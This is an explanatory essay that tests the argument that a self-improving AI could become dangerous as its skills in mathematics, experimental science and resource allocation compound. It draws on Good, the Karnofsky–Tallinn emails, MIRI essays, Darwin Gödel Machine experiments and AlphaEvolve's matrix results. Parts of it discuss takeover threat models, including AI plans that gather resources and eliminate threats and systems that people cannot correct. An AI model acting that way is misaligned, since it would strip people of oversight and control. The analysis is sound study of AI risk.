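# Could a self-improving AI become dangerous because its skills in mathematics, science and resource allocation compound?

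## The argument and the terms it uses

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. Mathematicians were writing about the idea by the 1950s, and it remained a thought experiment for half a century. Several AI companies now openly pursue it. Some researchers worry that a system able to improve itself quickly would need skills that are useful for much more than AI research. They worry that it would come to surpass human experts in those skills, giving dangerous power to the system or to the people directing it.

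Step by step, the argument has five premises:

1. An AI can improve its own technology quickly only if it is good at mathematics, at experimental science and at resource allocation, which means dividing compute (processing power), money and time among possible uses by weighing cost against expected benefit.
2. An AI can surpass human experts in all three.
3. Each gain in these skills makes the next gain easier or quicker to get.
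4. The same skills give power outside AI research, for instance in cyberattack or weapons design.
5. The aims of the system, or of whoever uses it, may conflict with other people's, and people may be unable to correct it.

Premise 1, the prerequisite claim, is about what self-improvement requires. Premise 3 is about rates of growth, and premise 5 depends on motives and institutions, so evidence for one premise is often not evidence for another. If an AI proves a famous theorem, for example, that supports premise 2 for mathematics but does not support premise 3. A reader could also accept the first four premises and still expect a good outcome, because they describe only an increase in what somebody can do, and harm is introduced only in the fifth.

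### AGI, recursive self-improvement and compounding

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans. The boundary is vague. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) reports a common feeling, with some dissent, that AGI requires roughly human performance on most of the capabilities that benchmarks measure. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a Californian non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI. Its essay *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) conceded that GPT-4 might already count as AGI on some definitions, so it used a more specific threshold, "STEM-level AGI", for systems that can reason about all the hard sciences at least as well as people do. Premises 1 to 3 do not strictly require AGI, because a system could be excellent at improving AI but very bad at running a hospital.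 Whether such narrow capability brings broad capability with it is disputed.

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is AI improving AI, by changing itself or by building a successor, so that each version helps to make the next. Ord uses the term very inclusively, so that it applies even if humans still do almost all of the work and the gains soon fizzle out. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reserves it for a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. RSI is therefore already under way in Ord's sense but has not started in Anthropic's ("We are not there yet"), though the two may agree on all the facts. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a working group that met in October 2026 to list the conditions under which RSI should go ahead. The members soon realised that they had to define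 the term, since AI already speeds up the making of the next model while humans carry out some of the steps.

The wide definition is better for testing the argument because it leaves the speed of the process and the extent of human involvement open to measurement, while the strict definition requires full autonomy. RSI also does not require a single program that rewrites its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a research system made up of AI agents, humans, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure. The system's defining feature is that improvements from one cycle add to its capacity for further improvement.

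Growth compounds when each gain makes later gains larger or faster, as when interest on savings earns interest. If engineers improve a model by the same amount every month, its progress doesn't compound, because the improved model doesn't help produce the next improvement. Progress begins to compound, though perhaps only weakly, once the engineers use the model to write their code and the next improvement arrives sooner as a result.

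### What the AI would be improving

An AI's "own technology" has several layers, some of which take much longer to change than others. The outermost is the scaffolding, or harness, which is the software around a model that gives it memory, tools and a workflow. Rewriting the scaffolding requires no new training. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental agent, already rewrites its own orchestration code, but Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) point out in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that it still depends on external benchmarks and human-engineered evaluation criteria.

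An AI could also change the model beneath the scaffolding by training it further, which adjusts its weights, the numbers it acquired in training. It could also improve the training methods, so that a successor model costs less to train or is more capable. This takes longer, because large training runs can last three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Improving chips takes longer still. An AI might design better chips for existing factories, or better tools and processes for making them, but hardware advances typically require years of manufacturing and construction. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because an improved system can return to research almost at once. Ord calls the time taken by one full round of the loop the "generation time".

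There is one more candidate for improvement, and it is easy to overlook. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, write a round of improvement as

X(k+1) = I(k)( X(k) ; Φ(k) )

X is whatever changes between version k and the next, such as the scaffolding or the model. Φ is the feedback, such as test results. I is the improver, the mechanism that proposes changes, evaluates them and decides which to keep. X can keep getting better while the improver stays the same. For example, a coding agent with a better memory may fix more bugs without getting better at choosing its next experiment. Liu and colleagues use the term RSI only when the improver itself improves. Zhang and colleagues make a similar distinction between weak and strong RSI, taken from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and judge that no deployed system has convincingly achieved the strong form.

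A rising benchmark score is evidence that X has improved, but premise 3 requires I to improve as well. The two may be hard to separate in language models. If the same model is both the system being improved and the researcher improving it, a gain in general ability could raise both X and I. That is a reason to take the prospect of compounding improvement more seriously than when programs tuned only a few of their own settings, but whether both have risen needs to be checked case by case.

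### Good's statement and the step it leaves out

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it, a condition that later quotations often omit.

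Good had been working towards this argument for some years. In an IBM lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) predicted an "explosion" and left open whether it would lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race. Good (1962) outlined how to build a machine with the intelligence of a "baby Newton", educate it, teach it its own construction, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. Good did not oppose building such a machine. In quotations collected by organism.earth, he says that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, and that one will, more probably than not, be built within the twentieth century.

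Part of the reasoning is sound. If humans built the first machine, and it is a better designer than humans, it should be able to build a better machine than itself, given similar resources. That second machine should be able to do the same. Ord observes that Good left even this repetition implicit. But repeated improvement does not have to lead to an explosion. Suppose the first gain is 10 percent and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine still designs a better one, as Good's argument requires, but the series levels off about 21 percent above its starting point. The gains might also stay the same size but take longer and longer to find.

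Good gave no reason to think that the ability to find improvements would grow faster than improvements become harder to find. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) makes this an explicit condition for an explosion, and economists have built growth models around it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, had similarly recast Good's paragraph as a question about growth rates of "cognitive reinvestment", asking how much a mind gains when it uses its intelligence to produce more intelligence.

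John von Neumann considered a similar problem in the late 1940s, before Good wrote. As Zhang and colleagues recount, he thought that machines below a critical size could make only simpler machines, but that above it the succession could become "explosive". Von Neumann never clearly defined this threshold, while Good assumed that a machine better than humans would be past it. Philosophers still disagree about this step. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) names David Chalmers as a defender of the argument and David Thorstad among the sceptics who find that it often rests on under-supported premises, such as rapidly accelerating growth.

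### Danger from compounding and danger from skill

People often confuse two versions of the argument. In one, compounding itself creates the danger. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* argues that an AI that has become better at improving itself is better placed to improve itself again, and so moves far beyond human ability. Ord explains that this speed would add to the risk because capabilities would outpace safety research and society's ability to respond. He adds that each new model might be so much more capable than the last that nobody could learn from the ill effects of moderately powerful ones, and that a developer a few months ahead of its rival could gain a commanding lead. These risks depend on premise 3, because if the gains fade, better systems arrive gradually and people have longer to test them.

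In the other version, the danger comes earlier, from the skills an AI must have before fast self-improvement can start. MIRI's 2023 essay comes close to this view, locating the danger in scientific ability and the plans it makes possible, because a plan for achieving something extremely hard is more likely to succeed if it also gathers resources and eliminates potential threats. Self-improvement plays little part in this argument. The essay gives mostly other reasons to expect science-capable AI to pass humans quickly, including that evolution never optimised human brains for science and that software can use more hardware. In the emails of Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), Holden Karnofsky, a charity evaluator, similarly judged that an AGI able to improve its own code could probably already design technologies for taking over the world.

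Different evidence would refute each version. If diminishing returns stop the feedback, the compounding version fails, but the skill version is unaffected because it doesn't depend on premise 3. If instead premise 1 is wrong, and a narrow talent for machine-learning engineering is enough to improve AI rapidly, then self-improvement would not be a sign that the dangerous skills were already present. The compounding version could still hold, at first with a system that is superb at AI research and mediocre at biology or strategy. Chan and colleagues allow for this unevenness. They write that AI may become superhuman in narrow domains long before it does so generally, which would give society more time to respond.

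The skill version needs fewer premises but relies more heavily on those it keeps. Because it doesn't assume runaway growth that would multiply a modest lead, premise 4 has to hold for a system that is only somewhat better than human experts and quite possibly has rivals of similar strength. The choice of version also affects which precautions make sense. Limits on automating AI research are meant to curb compounding. If expert-level skill is dangerous on its own, those limits may delay it but do nothing about systems that already have it.

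### Why the question became practical in 2026

According to Conitzer, recursive self-improvement (RSI) remained a theoretical, futuristic idea for over half a century. That changed when AI became able to do much of the work of AI development. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. That same month, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60 percent, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported.

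OpenAI had also published concerns about RSI in December 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes a later OpenAI statement that today's systems show "early signs" of RSI, and reports that the Japanese research organisation Sakana AI has launched an RSI Lab. Conitzer lists start-ups also working on RSI, including Ricursive Intelligence and Recursive.

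Announcements like these are good evidence of effort but much weaker evidence of results, and some of the companies making them may soon be selling shares at very high valuations. Conitzer grants the point but wonders whether any firm would advertise how damaging its product can be. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) argues that "self-improvement" covers several different achievements, and that the existing ones do not come close to self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that keeps speeding up even when human labour and compute stay fixed. Anthropic's own expectation is less dramatic than its headline. It sketches three futures and thinks the middle one is likely, in which AI does most of the development work, efficiency gains compound, and humans still set research directions and judge the results. In that future, premise 3 holds to some degree without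 any AI building its successor alone.

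## Which skills an AI needs before it can improve itself quickly

Premise 1, the prerequisite claim, can be read in two ways. The strict reading is that all three skills are necessary, so an AI that was bad at mathematics, experimental science or resource allocation could not improve itself quickly. The weaker reading is that an AI that improves itself quickly will normally have the skills already, though other routes exist. Both readings are easily confused with the separate claim that the skills are sufficient, meaning that any AI with all three would soon start improving itself quickly.

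The argument for danger needs only the weaker reading. If most of the likely routes to fast self-improvement pass through expert-level science, then a fast self-improver is probably a capable scientist, even if there are a few exotic exceptions. Whether the three skills are sufficient matters for prediction, because an observer who sees them in a system would then know whether to expect acceleration next.

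### Karnofsky and Tallinn on which comes first

In May and June 2011 Karnofsky and Tallinn argued about this order in a phone call and a long run of emails. Jaan Tallinn is the Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype, and Karnofsky wanted to know whether the Singularity Institute, as MIRI then called itself, did useful work. (Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was also on the call.)

Karnofsky noted that machines overtook humans at arithmetic almost overnight once people knew how to make a machine calculate, and that none of them rewrote its own code to do so. He thought the same might happen with prediction. If researchers worked out how people turn data into predictions, they could run the same method on better hardware and have an AGI that reports the likely results of different actions, much as Google Maps shows a route without driving the car. Tallinn asked whether such an algorithm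 would really be easier to write than a program that improves itself. On 15 May he answered his own question, arguing that developers would reach superintelligence more easily by using early versions of a system to develop later ones. He compared this to the way programmers use compilers, which translate code into a form a machine can run, to compile the compilers themselves.

Karnofsky doubted that a computer less intelligent than humans could rewrite itself, alone, until it overtook them, though he did not object to people using software to write better software. He questioned how the program would tell a good change to its code from a bad one. Trial and error can produce a superhuman chess player because the programmers know the rules and can simulate the game. For general intelligence, they would seem to need either a perfect simulation of the world or a formal account of what general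 intelligence is, and anybody who had such an account could build the AGI directly.

On 26 May Karnofsky argued that an AGI able to usefully modify itself could probably already design world-conquering technology. An AGI might easily be intelligent enough to create all-powerful weapons and cure every disease, he wrote, and still be unable to change its prediction algorithm in ways that it knew to be improvements in every domain. Millions of years of trial and error in the real world had shaped the human algorithm, and the AGI would have no equivalent. He thought the owner of an AGI that could modify itself would have little reason to use that ability, and he worried more about what a greedy owner might do with the tool than about the tool escaping control.

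Tallinn replied on 13 June that a system that could design superweapons but not program was effectively a narrow AI. He argued that its owners would be open to attack in domains it handled badly, and that it would be poor at predicting people who were better than it in those domains. Karnofsky rejected the label. He thought that improving on evolution's algorithm without evolution's trials, rather than programming, was the main difficulty, and that it might be beyond an intelligence of any level.

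On 21 June Tallinn wrote "i stand corrected" and agreed to treat the system as a full AGI, better than the best human teams at every intellectual task, "including programming itself". He conceded little by this, because he defined programming to include the design of algorithms, which assumed the disputed ability. But he also gave reasons to expect that ability. Human cognition evolved recently, so it is probably far from optimal. Evolution had to build it from unsuitable materials and selected for the survival of genes rather than for good thinking. A non-human mind that could follow extremely long chains of inference would also notice easy improvements that people miss. Karnofsky granted that some of these arguments had merit, but could not say whether they outweighed evolution's head start. He concluded that there was a substantial probability that an AGI could improve its own algorithm,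 and a substantial probability that it could not, or not efficiently.

Tallinn and Karnofsky still disagreed in their last emails. Tallinn gave a probability of less than 10 percent, and probably less than 1 percent, to a scenario in which the first AGI was a reporting tool, had no side effects and was never used to build a different kind of AGI. Karnofsky thought a reporting tool was the most likely form for an AGI to take, and thought it even more likely that people equipped with narrow AI would make the institute's work obsolete before any AGI existed. He attributed their remaining disagreement more to philosophy and intuitions about how people would use AI than to computer science. He also restated his claim about order, limiting it to a program that could improve itself "without human help or time-consuming real-world experimentation".

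That qualification makes the claim hard to test against events, because AI development in 2026 uses a great deal of both. In other respects the record is mixed. Developers who have their models write most of the code for the next model are doing roughly what Tallinn described with his compilers. They also did not need a formal account of general intelligence first. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes the current method as training large networks to predict human-made text and other data, then tuning them in several further stages. Karnofsky's point about grading has held up much better. The same report lists an "Evaluation Problem" among the main obstacles to superintelligence. Self-improvement may stall or degenerate unless methods for judging new systems improve as fast as the systems do, and nobody has solved this problem.

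If Karnofsky was right about the order, compounding would only accelerate a danger that already existed, and anyone who treated self-improvement as the warning sign would notice the danger too late. If Tallinn was right, AI could contribute to its own development long before it could design a superweapon. People could then see the improvement while the systems were still fairly weak, though for how long would depend on premise 3.

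### Bensinger's case for one package

In MIRI's 2023 essay, Rob Bensinger gives a reason to expect the skills to arrive together. Human brains can do astrophysics and category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, although none of our distant ancestors survived by being good at either. The abilities that natural selection favoured for other purposes made all the sciences possible at once. Bensinger expects the same to happen with AI. He accepts that somebody could in principle build a system that matches good scientists in one hard science but lacks the basic machinery for the others, though he very strongly expects people to find a general reasoner first.

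He treats resource allocation as part of the same set of skills. A Go program can represent its whole game exactly, but nobody can simulate the physical world in full, so a general reasoner has to choose how much detail to model. It must also direct a large share of its computation to the few questions that bear on its problem, or it will use up its time on minor details. If that is right, a system that is good at science already has some of the skill needed to manage a research budget, at least for its own thinking time.

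Bensinger's follow-up essay, *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, requires only that a STEM-level system have "the basic mental machinery" of science. Such a system could still be bad at physics because, like many clever people, it never learned the subject. This allowance is fair, but it makes the claim harder to test. If an AI does well in mathematics and badly in biology, the gap could be explained by missing machinery or missing knowledge, and only missing machinery would be evidence against his claim.

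Bensinger also expects a STEM-level system to pass humans almost at once. He compares this to Go, where within a year AI went from being too weak to win a match against the worst professionals to being unbeatable by the best. Besides the advantages in the previous section, he cites working memory. People can barely multiply two smallish numbers in their heads, while a machine could in principle hold thousands of mathematical structures in memory and find the connections between them. Finding a capable model also takes far more compute than running it, so its developers would have the hardware to run many copies. He thinks several of these advantages would each be enough alone to take an AI past humans, so an AI would stay at human level for long only if it lacked all of them.

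This is a good argument against expecting AI to stop exactly at the human level. It is a weaker argument about speed, because an advantage is enough on its own to speed up research only if it addresses whatever is holding the research back. Pocket calculators have been better than people at arithmetic for decades, but they cannot do scientific research, and a very large working memory does not make a chemical reaction finish sooner.

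The two halves of Bensinger's case are also in some tension. He expects AI to outdo humans partly because engineers can optimise a system directly for mathematics or engineering. But if engineers can train a system directly for one science, it need not become skilled in all the sciences together, and the human precedent is weaker evidence about machines than he takes it to be.

The risk depends a good deal on how long AI would stay near human level. In the LessWrong discussion of *The Problem*, a later MIRI statement, one commenter judged that three years with near-human AGI would make an AI takeover look about three times less likely. Bensinger doubts that anyone should count on having that much time. As he understands it, even Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher known for expecting a gradual transition, does not expect much time between human-level science and superintelligence.

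### Evolution and self-play

Evolution supports Bensinger's view of the product, but it is also the standard counterexample to the strict reading of premise 1, which treats skills in mathematics, science and resource allocation as necessary. Natural selection produced people who do mathematics, plan experiments and weigh costs against benefits, although it did none of these things itself.

The evolution of intelligence on Earth is not enough to show that blind search reliably produces it. Any observer would live on a planet where intelligence evolved, whether that happens on one Earth-like planet in ten or on almost none. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarises a 2012 paper in which Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom concluded that this selection effect complicates the evolutionary argument without crippling it. One of their reasons was that traits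 related to intelligence also turn up in octopuses, crows and elephants, and the selection effect does not bias that evidence.

The amount of computation required is the bigger problem for anyone who wants to copy evolution. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote an influential report on when to expect transformative AI, estimated that evolution used about 10^41 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The fastest supercomputers perform roughly 10^18 of these a second, so a million of them would need about three billion years. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* uses energy consumption to set an upper bound of 2 × 10^40, which would still take the same machines more than 600 million years.

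These estimates of the computation needed to simulate evolution are very rough. *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report* (2022) argues that Cotra counted the computation needed to simulate neurons but left out the complex environment in which the animals lived, and that the true figure could be many orders of magnitude higher. A smarter search than natural selection would need less computation, but *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (2018) quotes an earlier estimate that it might have to reduce the amount by as many as thirty orders of magnitude.

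Premise 1 is about *quick* improvement, and evolution was slow. Evolution was also not self-improvement in the sense of the previous section's formula, because the organisms, X, changed enormously while the improver I, natural selection, stayed much the same. Human capability began to rise faster when people could add to the process themselves. Genewein and colleagues think that culture, meaning an accumulating store of knowledge and tools, did much more than genetic change to raise human cognitive ability in the recent past, and that the division of labour was another major cause. That history is more favourable to the prerequisite claim than evolution as a whole is, because the rapid improvement came late, and growing knowledge and better organisation drove it.

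Self-play is a better challenge, because it is fast. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, reached superhuman strength in chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. A neural network suggests promising moves and evaluates positions. A search uses these to look further ahead, and usually finds better moves than the network alone. Training the network on the search results improves its suggestions, so the next search starts from a better place. The program improves this way without any skill outside the game. In 2011 Karnofsky could still write that superhuman chess had come mostly from people working out the right algorithm, not from a program that taught itself from the rules. AlphaZero taught itself chess from the rules in 2017.

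His distinction between chess and the world still holds, though. A game has known rules, so a computer can simulate it millions of times, and every game ends with an indisputable result. AlphaZero's network also improved without any change to the learning method or architecture that its human makers had given it. Evolution is general but extremely slow, while AlphaZero's learning was fast but confined to games. A counterexample to the claim that the three skills are prerequisites would have to be a system that is both fast and general without them. It would also need a reliable way to grade changes whose effects show up only in the open world, using little time or computation.

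### Where the skills sit in a self-modifying agent

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, an AI that would need mathematics to improve itself. It would rewrite its own code only after proving that the rewrite would increase its expected utility, a measure of how well it can expect to do at its task. The machine was never built, because in practice nobody can prove this for most changes to an AI. For instance, an extra testing tool may help one coding agent and confuse another, depending on how developers trained the underlying model.

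In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested each self-modification instead of requiring a proof that it would help. Their system keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, and has it read the logs of its own failures, propose a new feature and write that feature into its own code. The system then scores the new agent on a benchmark and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. After 80 rounds, the score had risen from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The full system also beat a version in which the original, unimproved agent wrote all the changes, so the improved agents seem to have been better at making further improvements.

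None of this took much mathematics, which counts against the strict reading, but the process still drew on the skills in question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that wrote the changes, was already a capable programmer, and the experiment did not alter its weights. People chose the tests and wrote the rule that decides which agent gets the next attempt. That rule, which favours agents with high scores and few offspring, is a small piece of resource allocation. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, whose main novelty is a different rule that guides the search by a measure covering a whole clade, meaning an agent and its descendants.

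The claim that these skills must come first can be true of a research process without being true of the AI inside it. Someone or something has to design informative tests and decide where effort goes, but the AI can manage with less skill while people do this work. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that no one had a workable Gödel machine until powerful language-model agents existed. That fits the weaker reading of the claim, since the loop only started to work once it contained a broadly capable model.

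Coding is a convenient place to start because an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at rewriting itself. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hyperagents* that this does not hold for most tasks. An agent that learned to write better poetry, for example, would not necessarily get better at changing its own code. They therefore let the system edit both the part that does the task and the part that proposes changes. Versions that had developed while reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots were then good at producing agents for an unrelated task, grading Olympiad-level mathematics solutions. Nearly all of the benefit came from the part that proposes changes, which had acquired a persistent memory and a way of tracking performance, among other things.

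This suggests that some of the skill of improvement is fairly mundane and separate from expertise in any subject. Keeping records of what worked is part of experimental science, but it adds little to how dangerous a scientist could be. The experiments were small, used fixed tasks and frozen models, and did not show that improvements made further improvement faster. It is unknown how far record-keeping alone can improve a system without a strong underlying model.

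There is another reason to doubt that the three skills are enough. *When Machines Improve Machines* argues that people build and improve tools using a huge collection of other tools. An AI expert in all three skills would still depend on chip factories, power stations and many specialised instruments. Genewein and colleagues add that even researchers who exist only as software and think at superhuman speed have to run ever larger experiments and wait for the results. Such an AI might improve its software quickly, but its skills would not guarantee this.

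### How evenly the skills have arrived

The three skills do not seem to belong to one package, because 2026 models are better at some of them than at others. The mathematical results that Genewein and colleagues list include a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe a fluid under an outside force, can blow up in finite time. The list also includes hundreds of manuscripts from a single batch, many of them in a form that the proof-checking program Lean can verify, and a Lean-formalised proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum speed-ups. Models are also strong at programming, and one AI run translated a 500,000-line codebase into another language in under two weeks.

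The same report finds that models still struggle to make robust decisions in interactive environments, where each choice changes what the system will face next. Running a research programme requires such decisions. But the two studies the report cites as evidence date from 2025, and models have improved so much since then that the weakness may well be smaller now.

The picture is less clear for experimental science. Genewein and colleagues think that recent "AI Scientist" systems show potential for independent discovery. They also describe an "abstraction barrier", their co-author Alexander Lerchner's hypothesis that models trained on human writing inherit human concepts and may be unable to form fundamentally new ones. They think it highly improbable that a modern model trained on just as much text, but only on science from before Newton, would reason its way to general relativity. The example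 is suggestive but somewhat unfair, because no individual human could have done this either; it took many people, many instruments and a few centuries.

The kind of system that produced these results lends some support to Bensinger's view. Large language models can prove theorems, write software and help to generate biomedical hypotheses, which is roughly what one would expect if a general reasoner came before the narrow ones. But these skills have matured at different rates. The most likely explanation is again that some work is faster to grade. A computer can check a proof or run a program's tests within minutes, while a bad choice of research direction may take months to show.

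An AI that is excellent at mathematics and code but mediocre at judging what to try next can still speed up AI research a good deal if people make those judgments. The claim that an AI needs good judgment before it can improve itself quickly will be properly tested when developers hand over those decisions too. If progress stayed just as fast with a model that was still bad at designing experiments and allocating compute, even the weaker reading of the claim would be wrong.

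## What mathematics adds to self-improvement

Mathematics can make an AI better in four main ways. A new algorithm may do the same computation in fewer steps, so the same budget covers more training. A better optimisation method, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors, may bring the network to the same quality sooner. A more accurate formula for how performance depends on a model's size and training data may save a developer from spending months training a model that is too large or too small for its data. A proof may establish that a change, such as a simpler circuit on a chip, does not alter any results.

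By late 2026, AI systems had solved mathematical problems that human experts had failed to solve for decades, so premise 2 looks secure for mathematics. It is less clear how much that skill helps to improve AI.

### Multiplying matrices with fewer multiplications

Neural networks spend most of their running time multiplying matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers, so a faster method would help a great deal. The textbook method needs eight multiplications of single numbers to multiply two 2 by 2 matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, by first adding and subtracting some entries and then recombining the products. The entries can themselves be smaller matrices, so the same method can compute each of the seven products. Using it twice in this way multiplies 4 by 4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, while the textbook method needs 64.

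For 56 years nobody found a reusable scheme with fewer than 49 for ordinary numbers. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, presented a Google DeepMind system that found one with 48, for matrices of complex numbers. ("Reusable" matters because mathematicians already knew schemes with fewer than 49 that stop working when the entries are themselves matrices.)

AlphaEvolve combines Google's Gemini language models with automatic grading. People supply a starting program and a function that scores its output. The models read earlier programs with their scores and propose edits, a computer runs and scores each edited program, and the better ones become material for further edits. AlphaEvolve reached the 48 multiplications indirectly, by improving a program that searches for such schemes. Its 15 successive changes to that program included switching to a different optimiser, adding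 random noise to make the search explore more, and adding a penalty that pushed the answers towards whole and half numbers, which a computer can check exactly. The search programs it developed broke the record for 14 matrix sizes, though for 3 by 3 and 5 by 5 matrices they only equalled it.

The saving grows with the size of the matrix. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns can be split into a 4 by 4 grid of blocks six times, because 4^6 = 4,096. Strassen's method then takes 49^6 multiplications and the new method takes 48^6, which is 11.6 percent fewer. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), the number of multiplications in the new method grows roughly as the number of rows to the power 2.792. The exponent for Strassen's method is 2.807.

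In autumn 2026 an internal OpenAI model proved that matrix multiplication methods exist with exponents arbitrarily close to 9/4, or 2.25. The previous best was about 2.371. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) then gave an explicit algorithm. On 24 November OpenAI released the model's proof, with a Lean version, that no method can have an exponent below 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains that the manuscript also shows that multiplying two n × n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions are not counted. The Lean version covers the exponent but not this exact bound.

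| Method | 4 by 4 | 4,096 by 4,096 | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 64 | 68.7 billion | 3 |
| Strassen (1969) | 49 | 13.8 billion | 2.807 |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | 48 | 12.2 billion | 2.792 |
| Floor for any method (2026) | 12 | 67 million | 2.25 |

Researchers rarely know in advance where a line of self-improvement has to stop, but matrix multiplication does have a limit. However intelligent an AI becomes, it cannot multiply general matrices exactly with fewer multiplications than the mathematical minimum. It could still get around this limit by accepting small errors, or by designing a network that needs fewer or smaller matrices.

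### From fewer multiplications to faster training

On a real chip, much of the theoretical saving disappears. Fast methods need extra additions, and they write intermediate results to memory and read them back. Zhu, Cao and colleagues (2026) explain in *FalconGEMM* that this traffic often saturates the chip's connection to its memory and cancels the gain. Chip makers have also tuned the textbook method to run close to the hardware's peak speed. If additions and memory access took no time, one round of Strassen's trick would run about 14 percent faster than the textbook method, and two rounds about 31 percent. FalconGEMM, which picks a method to suit each matrix shape and chip, beat the standard libraries by 7.6 to 17.9 percent. That is a respectable share of the possible gain, but achieving it took more than half a century and much specialised engineering.

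Other attempts have done worse. AI developers often store numbers in only eight bits to save memory and time. In one experiment in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), splitting an eight-bit multiplication into 64 block products made it take 2.25 times as long, before any fast method was applied.

AlphaEvolve's scheme also had the drawback of using complex numbers. Neural networks normally use real numbers, and multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three real multiplications, which would more than cancel the saving. Within about a month, researchers found a version that avoids complex numbers, described in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025). The 9/4 algorithm is much further from use. Pass calls it "galactic" because its hidden constants are so large that it would be useful only for extremely large matrices.

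AlphaEvolve has still made AI training faster, but by more modest means. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that the system found a better way to divide large matrix multiplications into smaller pieces. This sped up an important kernel, a small program that runs one operation on the chip, by 23 percent and cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. The two figures are consistent if the kernel took up about 5 percent of training time, in which case even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only about 5 percent. AlphaEvolve also sped up the code for FlashAttention, a routine inside most language models, by up to 32.5 percent. Google Cloud reports that AlphaEvolve's method for scheduling tasks in Google's data centres recovers an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources.

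These savings are worth a lot of money to a company of Google's size, but they are small steps towards an intelligence explosion. It would take about 69 successive cuts of 1 percent to halve training time. This part of the self-improvement loop is therefore weak, though it does exist. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve works better with stronger language models, so a better Gemini improves the tool that helps to train the next Gemini.

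The saving in engineers' time may matter more. Google DeepMind said that optimising a kernel took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert effort. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that it had taken two days to find better rules for managing a cache, a small store of fast memory, when people had previously needed months. It also reported that Google had built one of AlphaEvolve's circuit designs into its next generation of AI chips, and that the payments company Klarna had doubled the training speed of one of its largest models. Google was promoting a product, so these are probably the best cases. But Klarna's result suggests there is more to gain where experts have not already spent years on tuning.

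### What AI had proved by late 2026

The results in pure mathematics are far more dramatic. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. The hypothesis is that certain zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line, which implies a very tight bound on how far the actual count of prime numbers can stray from the standard estimate. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge directed the search himself, starting with an easier version of the problem, and says Claude contributed a key idea near the end.

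The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than humans have ever written, according to an estimate in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). Within a day, independent mathematicians ran it through several proof checkers and confirmed that every step was valid. But hardly anyone can learn from it yet. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

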